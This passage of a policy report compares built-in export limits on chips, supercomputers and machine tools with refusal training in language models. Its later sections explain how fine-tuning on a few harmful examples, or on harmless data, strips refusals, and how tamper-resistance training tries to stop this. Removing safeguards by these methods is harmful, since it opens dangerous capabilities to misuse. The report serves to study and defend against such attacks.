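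The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on the H100 and complains that the industry wants proof at global scale before allowing anyone to deploy the technology. It is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible now that Nvidia requires its own customers to use timing checks, but it is still unclear whether the checks can withstand an owner who tries to defeat them.

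Another objection is that a tracking feature could become a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to spy on a chip or disable it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. A timing check needs only a signed reply and reveals little beyond a rough location. The objection applies more to a supplier lock. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Anyone who gained control of such a mechanism might be able to shut down data centres around the world. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act avoids this by prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

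Foreign customers may still dislike location checks and buy from Huawei or another rival. Nvidia has more to lose from this than the makers of relocation detectors did, because governments increasingly want AI systems that Washington cannot interfere with. The 2025 policy proposal would have made the check a selling point by letting companies in countries with a high smuggling risk buy up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence if the chips had approved security features, but only 200 if they did not. In November 2026, BIS formally withdrew most of the framework that the proposal was meant to amend, but the incentive would work under other rules too.

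Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not show who controls it or what it is used for. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's customers there, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Better timing could not distinguish these cases, because the chip's location would be the same in both.

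### Renting a chip that never moves

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting thousands of them in Malaysia and sending its data and programs over the internet. For years, American export controls did not cover this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

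A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

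That is about 760 H100s, which would cost $19 million at $25,000 each. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million on the measure used for the limit, so a rented cluster of that size would be well over it. A company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. Training a large model this way would be slow, because the chips need fast links to one another, but running a finished model would be affected much less.

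The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considered the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

No limit built into the chip could achieve the aim of this rule. A rented chip in Malaysia is at the location given in its paperwork, responds to the landmark on time, and does the same arithmetic for every customer. Only the data centre's operator can see who is using it. The operator can also check who owns the customer and close the account, which gives it much of the control that a supplier has over a hosted model. But a customer can hide behind a shell company, and the operator earns money from every customer it accepts.

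BIS has little direct power over an operator in Malaysia. Its main leverage is its control over future chip exports. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a business that needs new American chips every year, but it will become less serious as Chinese chips improve.

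## How often built-in limits were defeated and how they were enforced

Cutting off future supplies is only one way governments enforce export conditions. Enforcement matters for built-in limits because people may leave even an easily removed limit in place if they are likely to be taken to court for removing it.

### The tools of enforcement

Enforcement starts before the sale, when the exporter works out which entry on the control list covers the product. Under *Part 748*, the American rules on applications from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter can ask BIS for an official answer. *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* also requires some applicants to give information about built-in limits. For machine tools, for example, they must say whether the maker has downgraded the control system and whether anyone can upgrade it later. BIS presumably has to take the exporter's word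 for much of this.

A licence can set conditions on use, such as the early requirement that machine tools print a record of their work. Officials have struggled to use such records. Most of the current and former officials CSIS interviewed thought the licensing agencies lacked both the staff and the technical skill to analyse data from exported machines. One questioned how "a guy with a gun and a badge" could interpret the data.

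The Bureau of Industry and Security visits foreign buyers to carry out end-use checks. It rates a check favourable, unfavourable if there are signs of misuse or diversion, or unverified if the officer could not complete it. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place before shipment. A check after shipment can lead to a penalty or a place on a watch list, but the buyer already has the goods.

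Penalties fall mostly on exporters, because courts can reach them. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative cases with $108 million in civil penalties, sent 455 warning letters, and conducted investigations that led to 65 criminal convictions. Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of the civil penalties, so the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Both companies had sold to forbidden customers, and neither case was about a built-in limit. The convictions include people who smuggled guns to Mexico, so the total is a poor measure of enforcement involving advanced technology.

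A supplier can also refuse service, parts and updates, and supplying them can itself be an offence. In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of sending parts and software for milling machines that had helped to quieten Soviet submarines. The time limit for prosecuting the earlier sale of the machines had expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

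The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had money for 585 posts in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in fiscal 2013, according to GAO. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau planned to spend $239 million on defence-related work, including enforcement, about double the 2024 figure.

Some of BIS's problems have little to do with money. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports in fiscal 2024 for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. That share is not alarming in itself, because most exports are harmless. But of the 642 checks BIS approved over five years, 99 were still open, including 23 that nobody had ever carried out, and managers learned this from the auditors.

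### Supercomputers under guard

The most thorough supervision of an exported product was probably the American system for supercomputers in the 1980s, which relied on people and paperwork rather than a lock inside the machine.

*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) traces the system of supercomputer export controls to 1984. Japan had just learned to build supercomputers, until then an American speciality, and the two countries agreed on a plan to control exports to all other countries except Canada. India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the weather, but the machines are also useful for designing nuclear weapons and missiles.

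India asked Cray Research, the leading American supercomputer maker, for a model with two processors. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported in October 1987 that Washington would release only the single-processor version, at about $20 million. A minister assured the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models used identical processors. The Indian machine had less capacity. India signed the purchase contract and an agreement for Cray's software and maintenance on the same day in May 1988, according to a later answer to the Rajya Sabha (1988).

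The computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct US security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram 1996, *Fray over Cray*). The supervision seems to have worked at least once. Auerbach (1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*) cites Indian press reports that the centre turned away scientists who had asked to run urgent calculations for combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray used these reports as evidence for its safeguards. They are fairly good evidence, because they appeared as complaints about American highhandedness from people who had no reason to flatter Cray.

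A later version of the standard agreement survives in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer had to:

- use the computer only for purposes the bureau had approved;
- have security staff monitor it round the clock, inspect programs where necessary and delete any that broke the conditions;
- keep usage logs for at least two years;
- ask permission before upgrading the machine, moving it or letting anyone use it from elsewhere;
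- admit American inspectors at short notice.

For a machine meant for Israeli universities, Cray's own staff were also to have access, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

A plan like this works only if someone reads the logs carefully. GAO found that by 1998 the Commerce Department no longer reviewed them, and that it made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. Officials said that supervision was ultimately the exporter's job. They still checked that computers were where they should be, but scientists at the American weapons laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing.

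India had ordered another Cray for a research institute in Bangalore, but it pulled out in December 1992 after Washington had spent two years arguing over the safeguards. The $10 million computer had already been built. India had also spent $10 million developing a substitute, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. Auerbach reported that development took three years and that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray and sold for $350,000. Two of the first 14 buyers were Russian research institutes.

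People still disagree about what this proved. Cray said that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. Others argued that the dispute had delayed Indian weapons work by four years. That delay may have mattered less than it seems. According to a US Energy Department study cited by GAO, personal computers were adequate for designing simple nuclear weapons, and faster machines helped most when a country also had good test data.

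### The machines at the Russian laboratories

In January 1996 the United States relaxed its export rules for computers, which measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters could now sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia or China without a licence, but for military or nuclear buyers they needed one starting at 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters were responsible for deciding which kind of buyer they had. GAO counted 395 approved licences in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997.

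In early 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted that his ministry had bought several American supercomputers. They came from Silicon Graphics in California and were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Johnston puts them at about 4,500 MTOPS. The company said the buyer had told it the computers were for environmental science, but the laboratory's own website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, and a Commerce Department handbook listed it as a weapons design facility.

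IBM's Moscow subsidiary had sold 17 computers to another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. It told headquarters that they were for oil field research, according to Miller's *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (1998). The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998. It also received a $171,000 civil penalty and a suspended two-year export ban, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). Silicon Graphics did not plead guilty until 2003, when it agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

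American courts could punish the sellers but could not recover the computers. Russia refused to return IBM's machines, and 16 of them went to a civilian computing centre only after the two governments reached an agreement, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reported.

These computers came without supervision, so nobody at either laboratory had to get past a guard or falsify a log. In response, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia, China and India, and required a visit to every one after the sale. In December 2000, GAO still judged the control system ineffective.

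The rule change also lawfully ended some supervision. Computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, so Washington could approve a supercomputer for a secret Israeli military site that American staff could not enter, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

### Mitutoyo's false limit

With the supercomputers, regulators worried mainly about the customer. Mitutoyo, a leading Japanese maker of precision measuring instruments, was itself the cheat.

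Mitutoyo's coordinate measuring machines check the shape of a part in three dimensions. They can measure cylinders very precisely, which is useful both for making cars and for building centrifuges to enrich uranium. Japan required a licence for the more accurate models. Toki and Lieggi (2008) describe how the company's leaders set up an "export management committee" to find ways round the rules. The committee produced software that made a machine seem less accurate than it was, so that the company could declare it below the licensing threshold. Customs officers who tested the machine would see the false figure. The company code-named the program "CoCom", after the international export-control committee.

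This looked like a built-in limit from the outside, but the customer was getting the full accuracy. An officer who tested only the machine's output could not tell a real limit from a fake one. He would have had to examine the software, or measure something whose size he already knew and calculate the errors himself, and even that might not have been enough.

Mitutoyo also sent machines through its offices in Singapore and Malaysia. International nuclear inspectors found one of its devices in late 2003 or early 2004, according to NTI, a nuclear security group. One machine had reached Libya through the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Investigators said Mitutoyo had exported some 10,000 sensitive devices since about 1995, most of them illegally, according to *Mitutoyo tied to Iran, North nuclear quests* (The Japan Times, 2006).

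The charges covered five exports. Mitutoyo admitted breaking the law, and in June 2007 a court gave four former executives prison sentences and fined the company 45 million yen, about $350,000. If half of the 10,000 exports were illegal, the fine came to about $70 per illegal export. The export ban must have hurt the company far more than the fine. The government barred it from exporting anything for six months, then restricted its exports of computer-controlled measuring machines for two and a half years, according to Quality Magazine's *Industry News* (2007).

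### The limits compared

The goods differ widely in who could lift the limit and in how much anyone knows about its removal:

| Good | Where the limit sat | Who could lift it | Main way round it | Known removal cost | Evidence | Whom the law could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receivers | Firmware | Maker | Unrestricted or home-made receivers | Unknown | Weak: no public record from missile programmes | Exporters |
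| 9-hertz thermal cameras | Often firmware | Maker; perhaps a skilled owner | No documented case | Unknown; almost nothing for a similar commercial limit | Weak for frame rate, good for the commercial case | Exporters of cameras and unlocking software |
| Export-grade browsers | Software and shared protocols | Any user | Free add-on or foreign software | A few minutes | Strong: public demonstrations | American exporters, but not foreign programmers |
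| Relocation locks on machine tools | Sensor and passcode | Maker | Machines without locks; false buyers | $5,600 to $11,200 advertised, untested | Mixed: undercover reporting and customs data | Makers and dealers in cooperating countries |
| Slowed AI chips | Chip; exact method unpublished | Nobody, according to Nvidia | Smuggled full-speed chips | No known removal | Fair: many skilled owners, no reported success | Nvidia and smugglers within American reach |
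| Nvidia's mining limiter | Chip, firmware and driver | Nvidia | Nvidia's own faulty driver, then mining software | Almost nothing | Strong: published tests | Nobody: the limit was commercial |
| Supervised supercomputers | Guards, logs and licence terms | US government | Unlicensed sales; India's Param | $10 million and three years for the Param | Strong for illegal sales, thin for misuse | Exporters |
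| Mitutoyo's machines | A pretended limit in software | No real limit to lift | False declarations by the maker | None for the customer | Strong: admissions and convictions | The company and its executives |

The costs are not directly comparable, because the Param figure is the cost of developing a substitute, while the machine-tool figure is an asking price for modifying one machine. The firmest evidence also tends to come from limits that failed in public and from cases where removing the limit carried little risk, such as hobbyists who unlock cameras and post the results on forums. Arms factories that unlock lathes don't publicize it.

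### Why nobody can give a failure rate

No one can calculate how often built-in limits fail because, as with the relocation locks on machine tools, customers who defeat them hide it and nobody knows how many others tried. Court records provide evidence slowly. BIS opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus in the two years that auditors examined, and had closed only seven.

Inspections might seem to offer a way out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the ratings for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023:

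| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 13.9% |

BIS sends its officers where it suspects trouble, so neither the 5.6 per cent figure nor the 19.5 per cent figure, which assumes that every unverified buyer cheated, shows how common cheating was among all buyers. The ratings also cover export rules in general, not just built-in limits.

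Suppose customers defeat the limit on 100 of 10,000 exported machines, a true rate of 1 per cent. Inspectors visit the 50 most suspicious buyers and find 10 defeats, a rate of 20 per cent. If they had picked 50 buyers at random, they would most likely have found none. Skilled cheating can lower the measured rate, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

Statisticians can't correct for the bias in BIS's sample of checked shipments because they don't know how likely each shipment was to be chosen. BIS's specialists picked shipments in different ways. One looked back 12 months and another five years, and most did not know about or use the bureau's own guidelines. They kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. The auditors concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance.

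What becomes public also depends largely on luck. Mikhailov's boast revealed the computers at Chelyabinsk-70, and the Toshiba sale was discovered because submarines had become quieter. In the Mitutoyo case, prosecutors brought charges over five exports out of what may have been many thousands.

Researchers can test a limit by attacking it, as Blaze did with the Clipper chip, and counting how many attempts succeed. This measures how well the limit resists attack, but a government can't use it to learn how many customers are trying to defeat the limit.

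### What went with limits that lasted

Even without a rate of defeat, we can look for what the longer-lasting limits had in common, but with so few goods the answer is a matter of judgement.

Limits have been hardest to remove when the maker left the capability out of the product. There is no public report of anyone restoring an H800 to full speed. In 1998 GAO asked American agencies whether any country of concern had secretly upgraded an exported supercomputer beyond its permitted level, and they provided no evidence that one had. Some designs would have allowed an upgrade without the maker's knowledge, so GAO recommended that the government consider having exported computers physically altered to prevent it. By contrast, the export browser and the cheaper FLIR camera already contained the capability the customer wanted. But leaving a capability out doesn't stop customers from getting it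 in other ways. India linked small processors together, and Chinese companies bought smuggled chips.

Limits were also easier to enforce when customers kept needing the supplier. Johnston thinks the supercomputer controls worked until the mid-to-late 1980s because the machines were large, few in number and hard to use without prolonged help from the maker. This dependence does little if customers rarely need the supplier. For example, a machine tool that needs a passcode only after it is moved can run for years without its maker.

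The effect of the number of suppliers is harder to judge. The United States and Japan could run the 1984 plan by themselves, although American companies complained that Japan was less strict. When the US government relaxed its rules in 1996, it relied on a Stanford University study's conclusion that exports of computers below certain speeds could not be controlled. GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for this, and that Russia, China and India still could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS abroad without restrictions. The government may therefore have relaxed this control too early. But keeping suppliers together gets harder as a control list grows. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that CoCom's expanding lists weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect.

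Whether a limit held probably depended most on whether customers lacked a ready substitute. Foreign programmers could match American encryption using published mathematics, so the 40-bit limit could not keep a determined customer from strong encryption for long. By contrast, India needed three years to match a supercomputer.

These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one made the limits hold. Early supercomputers had nearly all of them, and export browsers had none. Nvidia's slowed chips are an exception. The capability was missing from the chips, there were few suppliers, and Chinese substitutes were weaker, yet smugglers moved large numbers of full-speed chips to China. The difference may be quantity, since a government can post guards around a $20 million computer but not around every $25,000 chip.

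Built-in limits rely on suppliers being honest and careful, and the fewer companies that can make or unlock a product, the more depends on each of them. Mitutoyo deceived customs, IBM's subsidiary misled its own headquarters, and Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that defeated its own limiter.

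## Fine-tuning removes trained refusals, 2023 to 2024

An AI model with refusal training still contains the capability it is meant to withhold, as the export browser did. In 2023, researchers found that a very small amount of further training could make that capability available again.

### What refusal training changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. The model is first trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. If that text includes chemistry books, the model's weights end up storing a good deal of chemistry, because chemical knowledge helps it predict what comes next in those books.

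Refusal training comes later and adjusts the same probabilities. After a harmful request it makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and neither change requires the model to lose any chemistry. The probability of a complete answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose a model without refusal training starts a certain harmful answer 80 per cent of the time and finishes 90 per cent of the answers it starts. It then gives the whole answer 72 per cent of the time. Refusal training can get this below 1 per cent just by reducing how often the model starts the answer to 1 per cent. The model still finishes 90 per cent of the answers it starts, so it can write almost the whole answer if something gets it started. Developers also have a reason to keep this knowledge in the model, since pharmacists need much of the same chemistry as poisoners.

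### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether refusals survive fine-tuning. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Their test had 330 harmful requests in 11 categories from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the team calculated the share that scored 5.

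They then fine-tuned both models on a few harmful requests paired with harmful answers, none of which overlapped with the test:

| Model | Harmful answers before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop the job, and the team told OpenAI about this before publishing.

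A model can't learn about malware, fraud and nine other subjects from ten examples, so the models must have had the knowledge already. The fine-tuning only changed whether they would use it. Removing the refusals also didn't reduce their performance on ordinary tasks.

These percentages measure how often the models broke the companies' rules, not how often an answer would have helped a criminal. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that judging practical harm would take expertise in each subject. Both models were far weaker than current ones, so many of their answers may have been of little use.

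### The first few words

A year later, a second team with several of the same members argued that fine-tuning can remove refusals because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*).

Researchers found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took a version of Llama with no refusal training and began its answers with a short phrase of this kind. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, a Google model, it fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent. The phrases made models with no safety training look nearly safe, presumably because text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

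The team then went through harmful answers token by token and measured how far the trained and untrained versions of each model disagreed about what should come next. They used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Here P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that the trained and untrained versions give to token w, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero when the two versions give every token the same probability. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer had begun, the two versions would have continued it in much the same way. When the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama model produced harmful text 42.1 per cent of the time.

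This would explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. When the team fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, the biggest changes were at the start of the answer, and six small weight updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

The way developers train refusals probably encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. If trainers instead score the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the harmful part, so they have nothing to penalise there.

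As a first remedy, the team trained Llama on the missing examples, which paired 256 harmful requests with answers that started harmfully and then switched to a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model produced harmful text only 2.8 per cent of the time. The training barely reduced its general quality. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its refusals, though in several cases less completely than before.

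A second remedy protects the opening tokens during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards every token in the examples. The modified method multiplies the push on each token by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is how many times likelier the token has become than it was in the original model, and β sets how strict the protection is. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and nothing changes. The team set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, which means that a token that has become ten times likelier gets only 2 per cent of the normal push. For tokens after the fifth they set it to 0.1, and the same token would still get 89 per cent. The model can therefore learn new material while its opening words stay close to the original. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time with this method and 88.9 per cent without it.

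The protection applies only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses the protected method. A supplier can require it for customers who fine-tune a hosted model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have since bypassed defences that protect only the opening of an answer.

The first-words explanation has held up fairly well, but it is probably incomplete. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two other proposed explanations: that refusals depend on a small part of the weights, and that fine-tuning lets a model revert towards its original training, which used far more data. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that even far into a harmful answer, a model's internal activity still shows that the answer is harmful, and the signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer. The model therefore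 seems to keep the information it would need to stop partway through, but standard training does little to make it stop there.

### What removal costs

Qi's team pointed out in 2023 that fine-tuning on at most 100 examples was enough to undo these models' safety training, for which developers had used thousands or millions.

In a 2023 experiment, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights to about 1 per cent. Adam Hadley cites the experiment in a July 2026 article for CTC at West Point, the terrorism research centre at the US military academy.

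Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model, which is on the low side for a leading system today, and a customer removes its refusals for $200. The customer has spent

$200 / $100,000,000 = 0.0002 per cent

of what the developer spent, or one dollar for every $500,000. The comparison is rough, because the $200 comes from an older model that was probably much cheaper to train, and larger models cost more to fine-tune. But if removal cost a hundred times as much, it would still come to only 0.02 per cent.

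A customer who wants a capable model that never refuses could build one for $100 million or alter an existing one for $200. By Schneier's rule, the refusals therefore provide at most $200 worth of protection. If the customer posts the altered copy and 1,000 people download it, the $200 cost works out to 20 cents per person. Hadley reports that altered models circulate on the same public sites as the originals. Researchers have also found ways to suppress refusals without any training.

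### Losing a safeguard by accident

The 2023 experiments also included fine-tuning on harmless data. The team used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and for Llama also LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Every combination they tried weakened the refusals:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
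|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their earlier training, or that training to be helpful might conflict with refusing. They gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and assumes the original safeguards remain. The company has no reason to look for a problem, and the tutor may work well until a student asks it something dangerous.

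Several remedies help a customer who wants to keep the model's refusals. When the 2023 team mixed refusal examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8 per cent to around 20 per cent, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. Protecting the opening tokens of the answers worked better. It reduced Llama's rate after training on conversation summaries from 23.4 per cent to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were almost as good. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting and adapts methods developed for teaching a model new skills without losing old ones.

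A customer who wants to remove the refusals will leave these remedies out. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of ways to remove safeguards, points out that any remedy applied during or after fine-tuning needs someone with central control over the process. With an open-weight model, nobody has that control.

Hardening a model's weights against fine-tuning may help only when customers weaken its refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After harmless fine-tuning, an ordinary Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 and a version hardened by other researchers averaged 0.26, a modest improvement. After deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85. A developer who tested the hardened version only after fine-tuning it on harmless data could easily conclude that it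 was safer to release.

### Models since 2025

The open-weight models that researchers have tested since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 still lose their refusals when fine-tuned, even though developers have had three years to respond.

Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five hardened ones. For every model, at least one method raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. When the team pursued harmful answers without limiting this loss, one model's accuracy on the test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Most of the models had up to 8 billion weights, but in early tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, the safeguards resisted tampering no better.

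Fine-tuning on harmless data can still remove refusals by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples gave harmful answers more than 52 per cent of the time, even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. That is much worse than the 2023 figures for Alpaca, but the models and their safety training were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the problem is growing.

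Refusal training seems to have changed less than one might expect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that a standard method still has a weak effect far into an answer. Training in stages made that effect 2.7 times as strong, which helped when someone other than the model had written the opening words of the answer.

There is less public evidence about the largest models. Hadley describes a pilot test in which two models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of harmful requests after other people had removed their safeguards. Hadley also cites a successful removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. But in July 2026 Hadley wrote that nobody outside the company could say how well the safeguards on its much larger successor, Kimi K3, would resist removal. A model of that size is too big for a hobbyist's computer, but a company could run an altered copy and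 sell access to it.

Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to remove its own safeguards. OpenAI seems to have published one for gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company applied its latest safety training to the larger gpt-oss model, then trained a copy to comply with harmful requests. The copy refused almost nothing and kept its capabilities.

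OpenAI then trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, simulating an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even these copies did not reach the level the company classes as "High" risk, which contributed to its decision to release the model. OpenAI had assumed that a determined customer would remove the refusals, so it based its case for release on what the model could do without them.

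## Training open-weight models to resist tampering, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI assumed that customers would remove gpt-oss's refusals, but other researchers have tried to make removal harder. They train a model before release so that it stays useful for ordinary work but fine-tuning it for harmful uses fails or costs too much.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, aimed to deter harmful fine-tuning rather than make it impossible. They wanted it to take so much data and computing that an attacker would prefer to train a new model from scratch. No defence of this kind can achieve more, because beyond that point training a new model takes fewer resources than modifying the existing one.

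The researchers trained a BERT-style language model, tiny by current standards, so that it could still learn to classify people's professions but could hardly learn to identify their gender. Penalising the model for encoding gender did not make an attacker's task much harder. Simulating the attacker's fine-tuning during training and penalising any progress it made worked much better.

### Rehearsing the attack

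Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied this idea to a modern chat model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They mainly wanted to keep the model from giving out knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks. Their method, called TAR, works as follows:

1. Give the model an initial safeguard. TAR trains it to turn text on the dangerous subject into random internal signals.
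2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.
3. Measure how well the attacked copy can now predict dangerous text.
4. Change the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, and in the same update train the model to keep its ordinary skills.
5. Throw away the attacked copy and start again from step 2, 750 times in all.

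Written as a formula, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(A(θ); D₁)] + λ₂ · L₂(θ; D₂)

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack A, and E for the average over the attacks. D₁ is a collection of dangerous text, and L₁ is lowest when the attacked model gives every token the same probability of coming next in that text. D₂ is harmless text, and L₂ is the model's error in predicting it, plus a penalty if the model's internal activity drifts from what it was after step 1. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For biology, the team used λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.

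Step 4 is the difficult one. With 8 billion weights, it takes too much computation to work out exactly how a small change to the original weights would affect the model dozens of updates later. TAR approximates this by calculating how the attacked copy should change, then making that change to the original.

The choice of L₁ also mattered. When the team trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error, it learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered. When the team instead rewarded evenly spread probabilities, the model eventually learned to hold the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

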